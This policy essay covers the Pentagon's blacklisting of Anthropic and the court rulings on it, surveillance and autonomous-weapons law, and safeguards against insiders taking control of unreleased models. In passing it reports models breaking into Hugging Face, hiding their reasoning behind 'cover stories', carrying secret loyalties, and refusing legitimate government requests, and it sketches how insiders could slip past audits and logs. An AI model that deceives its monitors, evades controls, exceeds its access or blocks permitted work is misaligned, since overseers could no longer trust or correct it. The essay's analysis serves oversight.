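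Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, the announcement would have barred a caterer that supplied an army base from using Claude to plan its menus. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge*. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue that year.

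### Who should set limits on the military?

The government bases its case on democratic accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but Amodei is unelected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had told him the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. A commander with minutes to respond to an attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. The government also argues that it can't inspect a model the way it inspects hardware. Judge Neomi Rao seemed to agree at a hearing in May, calling Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

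This argument has some force by the company test. Many people may like Anthropic's two limits, but a company that can impose them can also impose others. If one developer had the only good model, its chief executive could refuse to support a war, or agree to support it in return for a tax cut.

Anthropic accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons without a human, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic is well placed to judge the reliability of its own product. Its view on surveillance is a political judgement, on which it has no more authority than anyone else, though it has the same right to turn down the work.

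The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but argues that privacy should depend on statute rather than a company's choice. The dispute supports this view. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions after a few months of pressure, and a competitor was ready to replace it on the day of the ban. A company can also change its policy or its chief executive, and the public may never see the contract. A statute would bind the agency whichever model it used.

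Nobody in the case disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic. The lawsuits were about whether it could also punish the company.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and challenges to actions under each go to different courts. Section 3252, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to exclusions under the 2018 law, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

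| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |

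The Pentagon's only justification before Lin was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. But according to the evidence, a deployed Claude model doesn't change, Anthropic has no access to it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government then argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to hide something in a future model. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do that, and that Anthropic differed only in having questioned the Pentagon and argued with it in public.

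She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech. Its officials had made this hard to prove. Hegseth had publicly condemned Anthropic's "arrogance", and Michael had complained in his memo about the company's hostility in the press. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

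Lin also pointed to the government's later talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model. These talks are weaker evidence of bad faith, because a government could reasonably use a supplier's model to find software flaws and still keep it out of weapons. But the government could not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, because it conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

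In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, interpreted the 2018 law much more broadly. He gave "manipulate" and "deny" their everyday meanings, neither of which requires a bad motive. The risk therefore depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). They worried that such a model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

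Both courts may be right about the technology. Anthropic can't switch off a model it has delivered, but a model trained to refuse certain tasks will still refuse them. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who subvert products by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the department considers unreasonable. A software company that sold the Pentagon a program for 500 users and blocked the 501st might then be considered a security risk.

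The text of the 2018 law gives some support to both readings. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often interpret a general phrase by the specific words before it. That favours Henderson. But Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "adversary" in 2010, which suggests it wanted a broader law.

The different wording explains only part of the split. Lin was also judging the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's contractor boycott, which made the designation look more like a punishment. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under the 2018 law. The judges also disagreed about how far to trust the executive on national security. Katsas wrote that balancing the competing risks was up to the president and the secretary, while Lin thought deference could not excuse penalties based on so little evidence.

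The D.C. Circuit's decision left Claude excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin permanently blocked the other designation, along with the government-wide ban and the boycott, so civilian agencies could use Claude again. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal her ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court is likely to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Such forecasts deserve some caution, because Endrias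 and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, predicted in March that the designation would not last, and so far only one of the two designations has been blocked.

### Other ways to put pressure on a developer

A government can hurt a developer without calling it a security risk. It can let a contract lapse, withhold a security clearance or an export licence, challenge a merger, delay a permit for a data centre, or refuse visas to foreign researchers. If it held shares in the company, it might also be able to vote as a shareholder. These powers have legitimate purposes, so an official who uses one against a company isn't necessarily retaliating.

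The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies shows how hard it is to judge a government's motives. The reported facts do not show retaliation. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Both companies had disclosed that their models broke into outside systems, which gave the commission an ordinary reason to investigate. The commission also subpoenaed OpenAI, which had made a deal with the Pentagon. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

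Still, an investigation takes money and attention from a company even if it finds nothing. Anthropic said this one could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. A company that expects such costs may avoid offending the people who can impose them, even if those people intend no threat.

Courts can sometimes stop an abusive investigation. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a group that criticises conservative media, because the demand was probably retaliation. Judges in such cases examine the timing, what officials have said, and whether the action fits the problem it is supposed to solve. Lin had unusually good evidence, since Trump and Hegseth had posted their anger on social media. She noted that the Pentagon could also have enforced its boycott by quietly declining to sign contracts with companies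 that ignored it. If officials did that and said nothing publicly about their motives, a judge would have little evidence of retaliation.

Procedural rules make quiet retaliation harder. If an agency must decide on a licence by a fixed date, apply published criteria and give written reasons for refusing, an unexplained delay is evidence of retaliation. Congress would have to write those duties into law, and courts would have to be willing to enforce them even when an official cites national security.

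### Limits on surveillance

A contract that allows "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and American surveillance law has large gaps. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Federal agencies have still bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant, arguing that the ruling doesn't cover purchases. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but it never became law.

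Cost used to limit what agencies could do with such data. Suppose an analyst can review 50 people's records a day and works 250 days a year. Reviewing all of the roughly 260 million American adults once a year would take about 20,800 analysts. If a model could review each person's records for 10 cents, the same review would cost $26 million, and no analyst could object or leak the plan. Buying each record might be legal under the same rules as before.

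Officials may also interpret the law in secret. From 2006, a secret court accepted the government's argument that a law covering records "relevant" to terrorism investigations allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the court's order. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it the following month. For most of those years, a supplier bound by an "any lawful use" clause would have had no grounds to object.

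A better law would restrict what agencies do with data as well as how they get it. For example, it could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to compile a profile of an American from purchased records. Judges would need to hear from an independent lawyer arguing against the government, and to publish their interpretations of the law even if the facts stay secret. People would also need a way to find out that an agency had watched them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't prove that the law had affected them. A duty to notify people once an investigation ends would give some of them that proof.

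### Limits on autonomous force

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials have to review some of them before the military develops or fields them. It doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive but has to notify Congress of changes.

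A statute could be firmer, for example by requiring a named officer to approve each target, or each group of targets within a set area and time, and requiring the weapon to keep a record that investigators can check. Courts would be of limited help in enforcing this abroad, because American judges rarely review decisions about whom to attack. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by a father trying to stop the government from killing his son, an American citizen in Yemen, partly because the judge thought the question belonged to the elected branches. Enforcement would depend mainly on military investigators and on congressional committees that can see classified records. Judges are much more willing to intervene inside the United States, so they would be more likely to enforce a ban on using such weapons against civilians there.

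### What Congress can do

Section 3252 already gives Congress a part in supply-chain designations. It requires the defence secretary to tell several committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures. He sent them at the same time as the designation, so no committee could have used them to prevent it. Judge Lin counted the omission against the government, but the case reached court only because a company with expensive lawyers had sued.

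Congress has difficulty stopping an action after the president has taken it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote. It has to pass a bill, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each house, so if everyone votes, the support of 34 senators is enough for a president to keep a power that Congress has already granted.

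Congress can reverse this advantage through its control of the budget. The military needs new money every year, and Congress can forbid the Pentagon from spending any of it on profiling Americans without a court order. The president would then need a majority in Congress to remove the limit. However, such conditions usually expire with the budget, and few members of Congress know enough about secret programmes to tell whether an agency has complied.

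Congress could also settle the argument between Katsas and Henderson by amending the 2018 law to require hostile or deceptive intent. The Pentagon could still exclude a supplier that might sabotage its systems and refuse to buy a product with unacceptable terms, but it could no longer treat those terms as sabotage. This change would pass the government test with little harm to the military, because ordinary procurement rules already let it choose its suppliers.

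### Can courts act in time?

Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic on 26 March, less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In its April order, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That comparison leaves out the punishment's effect on other suppliers. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

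In early March, the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. The D.C. Circuit ruled 200 days after Anthropic filed its case. Even if Anthropic had won, the ruling might have come too late to save a smaller company in its position from bankruptcy. Courts protect a supplier best when they can suspend a penalty quickly. To do that, they need judges who will test a claim of urgency before accepting it and a government that obeys their orders.

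### Buying from several suppliers

A government that buys from several developers doesn't have to accept one company's terms. Buying this way answers Hegseth's objection to a corporate veto without forcing any company to do work it considers wrong. The Pentagon had this option in February and could use it immediately, as its deal with OpenAI shows.

Having several suppliers protects the public less, because an agency needs only one that will agree to its terms, and the penalties imposed on Anthropic make refusing riskier for all of them. A procurement law could help by requiring agencies to open large AI contracts to competition and to publish the usage terms where secrecy isn't essential, and by forbidding them to penalise a company in one contract for declining another. Courts would have to enforce the last rule, since agencies are unlikely to admit breaking it.

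### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Human officials can refuse an illegal order because they have consciences, fear prosecution or took an oath. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes a substitute for these motives in AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. Developers would design agents used in government and other high-stakes settings to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would be loyal to the official it works for, but only within those laws. The paper contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which would break the law for its user if it could get away with it.

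Earlier proposals called for programmers to translate each law into computer code, which works badly for words such as "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues argue that modern models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. They also want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on corporations, without necessarily giving them rights.

This would make the word "lawful" in the Pentagon's clause a stronger constraint. At present, government lawyers decide what is lawful and the model does what officials ask. Under the proposal, any company's AI agent would refuse an official's order to search Americans' private messages without a required warrant. The limit would come from laws passed by elected representatives, which answers much of Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives.

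Refusals would sometimes be wrong. The CDC's experience shows that a cautious model can block legitimate work, and a mistaken refusal in combat could get people killed. A partial solution is to borrow from military law, under which soldiers are expected to obey an order unless it is clearly illegal. An agent could likewise refuse only clearly illegal orders and refer doubtful ones to a human whose name goes on the record. Some illegal orders would still get through, but there would be evidence of who approved them.

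It also matters whose interpretation of the law the agent follows. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved interrogation methods that many people consider torture, and the department withdrew the main opinion two years later. An agent that deferred to the executive's lawyers would have assisted with those interrogations until then. An agent that relied on its developer's reading would give the company back the influence that Hegseth objected to. Published statutes and court rulings are a better basis, but they help only if courts rule on disputed powers promptly and in public.

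Developers can't safely adopt this design on their own while the D.C. Circuit's decision stands. If a supplier's motive is irrelevant, the Pentagon could argue that a model trained to refuse illegal orders is as much a supply-chain risk as one trained to refuse autonomous attacks. Congress would have to require law-following agents in government, so that a supplier who built one was complying with the law and no agency could legally demand its removal.

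## Which rules would make it harder for insiders to take control?

A government agency that buys a law-following agent gets a model that the developer has finished testing and decided to sell. The developer's leaders can use newer models months before they go on sale, perhaps without the restrictions that customers face. Rules meant to stop these insiders from taking control therefore have to apply before a model is released.

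### Models the public cannot see

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Her sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't measure how much more powerful the unreleased models are, but some of what unreleased models have done is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face.

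People inside and outside AI companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell only products built on them. This might keep dangerous hacking tools away from criminals. It would also make exclusive access permanent, and a few leaders would decide who could use the strongest systems and for what. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

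Many rules apply only once a company releases a model. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to others. A company's leaders and staff could therefore use a model for six months before the report is due, and if the company never releases the model, it never has to publish one. If the law required strict tests before release but didn't regulate internal use, a company would have a reason to keep its best model to itself.

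Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case about models that escape human control. Apollo, which tests models for deception, points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened long before outsiders would usually have tested the model. It also says that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use, as on the model. The same reasoning applies to a chief executive who misuses a model, because testing the finished product reveals little about what people did with earlier versions.

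### Safeguards inside a developer

Forethought proposes several safeguards that would also bind a company's leaders. The simplest is a published set of rules on what a model may do for anyone, including its owner. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers argue these would reduce productivity. The system later helps build a secret loyalty into the next model, because no law forbids this.

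Published rules could forbid AI models from helping insiders take control, and independent testers could try to make a released model break those rules. An insider could get around them by using an internal version trained to follow different rules, so outsiders would need to test the internal versions too.

In an audit for secret loyalties, outside specialists would examine a model, its training data and the code used to train it. An insider might show them one model and deploy another. An army could detect the switch by checking that the model it received had the same hash as the one the auditors examined. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

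Hashes can't show whether someone falsified the training records before the audit. A company far ahead of its auditors might also hide a loyalty in a way the auditors don't know how to detect. Reading a model's reasoning may not help much, since some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story", according to Mills's sources.

Logs of internal use would record who gave a model each task and how much compute the task used. Security staff or outside assessors could then look for work that nobody can explain. They would have to match each large job to a named project and ask the people working on it what it was for, because checking total compute use would not be enough. One per cent of the compute that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 is equivalent to about 17,400 Nvidia H100 chips, and use on that scale could easily be mistaken for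 idle capacity or failed experiments.

An insider who controls the logs could delete entries. The company could prevent this by immediately copying each entry to storage that its leaders can't alter. But an insider could also describe a private project as ordinary research, and only a reviewer who understood the work would notice.

Shared access can help even if nobody detects a plot. If other companies, public agencies and independent researchers can use equally capable models, they can learn what the developer's models can do, repair their own systems and prepare for an attack. A leader could weaken this safeguard by sharing an inferior version, or by giving outsiders too little compute to do much with a good one. Each additional user might misuse the model, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected companies. A law could keep access narrow but have someone other than the developer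 choose the recipients, and require the developer to give them access within a set time after its own staff begin using the model.

Under divided authority, anyone who wants to change how a model is trained, switch off its monitoring or take a large share of the company's compute needs approval from a second person who doesn't report to them. Forethought recommends that company security withstand even senior executives, and that no individual in government command enough military AI to carry out a coup. A chief executive could get around the approval requirement by appointing a friend or an obedient AI agent as the approver.

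Formal authority can also fail under pressure. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within days. The employees prevailed because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. If AI systems did the company's research, whoever controlled those systems might be able to ignore both the board and the staff.

Several safeguards work better than one only if different people control them. Suppose three checks each have an even chance of exposing a plot. If they work independently, a plotter has a one in eight chance of evading all three. If the chief executive can dismiss the people who run all three, evading one check may mean evading them all, and the plotter's chance rises to nearly one in two.

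Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. It still expects them to help, partly because a leader can't remove some of them alone, and partly because some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. The second reason fits Davidson's picture of someone who drifts towards dictatorship without planning it. It is less reassuring about determined plotters, who would start by replacing the people meant to check them.

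### What existing rules require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are frontier AI laws with duties that apply inside a developer. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and legislators amended it to resemble SB 53. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

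| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it apply to internal use? | Yes; large developers' safety plans must address it, and the state receives regular summaries of the risks | Yes, in much the same way | Partly; it applies during the development of models intended for the EU market |
| How soon must developers report serious incidents? | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
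| Does it protect whistleblowers? | Yes, if their job involves safety risks | Not specifically; general labour law applies | Signatories promise not to retaliate |
| Does it mention misuse by the developer's leaders? | Not as a risk | Not as a risk | No, but it lists concentration of power among the risks to consider |

SB 53's duties on internal use are valuable because they apply even if a model is never released. A large developer has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the law defines catastrophic risk by high casualties or financial losses from a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

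A takeover by a chief executive does not fit this definition well, because the model would be under human direction and obeying the head of the company that developed it. The company could therefore truthfully report a low catastrophic risk while one person had unlimited access to its best model. California could close much of this gap by adding unlawful seizure of power to the definition. The regular summary could also list who has access to models without restrictions and who approved the largest uses of compute.

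The whistleblower clauses come closer to addressing wrongdoing by a company's leaders. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. Safety staff can also take a concern to the state attorney general or federal authorities, and companies can't forbid this by contract. Until 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

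SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre engineer who noticed an unexplained training run would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. That law might not protect someone who reported a secret project that was dangerous but legal. A better rule would protect everyone who works at a developer, including contractors, but it would still depend on human workers knowing what is happening.

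The AI Act generally applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to analyse risks from weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also requires security against insiders, but mainly against those who might steal or sabotage a model, rather than executives who already have authority over it and might misuse it.

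### Outside assessors

Written reports let a company choose what outsiders see, so in September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to place outside assessors inside Anthropic. Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

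*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. The METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

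OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to test whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. This could expose some secret loyalties, although none of the four assessments specifically examines misuse by OpenAI's leaders.

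Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has only six weeks for its embedded assessment at OpenAI, starting in early December. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee may learn of a problem that the public can't.

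The assessors' access to employees is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The restriction on contact is serious if insiders are plotting to take control, because an employee who knows about the plot may not be on a list that management controls.

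What employees say is also hard to publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rules protect OpenAI from mistaken rumours while letting Apollo warn readers that something is missing.

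METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company's power to redact can limit what outside reviewers publish. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader power than the one it had described in October.

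METR could still publish its main conclusions, including a partial disagreement with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned that experts with deep access disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, but could not see enough of the evidence to judge who was right.

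Some critics doubt that these assessors can check a company at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, that its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditors have little to verify because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra's objection matters less for insider misuse, because an assessor doesn't need such methods to check whether a log is complete or whether two people approved a training run.

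Gyges's point about authority is the strongest criticism. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks. But a bank can't expel its examiners, and the law gives them access to its records. AI assessors can publish more freely than bank examiners, whose findings are usually confidential, but they have much less power to demand answers. A company's leaders could end the arrangement just when they had most to hide, although a sudden expulsion would itself warn the public.

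Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of compute, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, to assess it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A contract that large gives Accenture a strong reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic.

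Congress could fix much of this without requiring a licence to release models. A statute could guarantee assessors access to internal models, logs and employees, forbid developers to dismiss assessors without good cause, and require that they be paid from a common fund. It could also define what a company may redact. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, but a judge or an independent expert, rather than the company, could examine disputed passages in private and decide whether to redact them.

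### Could inspection help a government seize the technology?

An inspector who knows which unreleased models a company has, what they can do and who can run them also knows much of what a government would need to know to take them over. A president who learned that a company had a model able to break into any foreign network might declare an emergency and demand the model. By the government test, an inspection law could therefore do harm even if every inspector was honest.

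Secrecy only partly protects companies from this. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 even though no federal law gave it inspectors inside the company. The government can also learn about models by buying them or issuing subpoenas, and company leaders who want its support can tell it about them privately. Without outside inspection, the public could be the last to learn of a secret agreement between a president and a chief executive.

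An assessor only needs to run tests and read logs on the company's premises to inspect a model, while a government that wanted to seize and use it would need its parameters, enough chips and people who could operate it. The law could therefore forbid assessors to copy models or training methods, and forbid regulators to pass what they learn to the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

Such a ban might not survive an emergency. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of American census records, and the Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service the names of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. It is safer for companies to keep the most sensitive details to themselves and report only what outsiders need to detect abuse, because officials can't misuse information they never received. Employing assessors at a nonprofit instead of an agency also helps, though a government could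 still subpoena them.

### Reporting to several bodies

If every warning goes to one agency, whoever controls that agency can suppress them. The congressional joint committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission had a legal right to full information but depended on the commission to provide it. An AI assessor should therefore report directly to the legislature and the regulator at the same time. California's SB 53 lets state officials pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but doesn't require them to.

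Legislators also need people who can understand the reports. A committee that relied on the regulator to explain a report would have little protection if the regulator wanted to play it down. Forethought recommends building expertise in both the executive and the legislature. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it stopped funding the office in 1995.

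More recipients make leaks more likely. If each of five bodies has a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 per cent. That would be a large risk to take with the details of a hacking tool, but many facts that would expose an insider are much less sensitive. All five could learn that a company had refused an assessor access, that its logs had a gap or that one executive had approved an unusually large training run. Only one or two of them could hold the technical evidence.

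Courts would be useful because they can act on a report without taking charge of the company. An assessor who discovered missing logs could ask a judge to order the company to preserve the rest and restore access. The judge could also appoint an independent expert to examine any secret evidence. If the president controlled the federal regulator, a state attorney general or a congressional committee should also be able to ask for that order. The company would need a right to a quick appeal, so that none of them could use a false alarm to shut it down.
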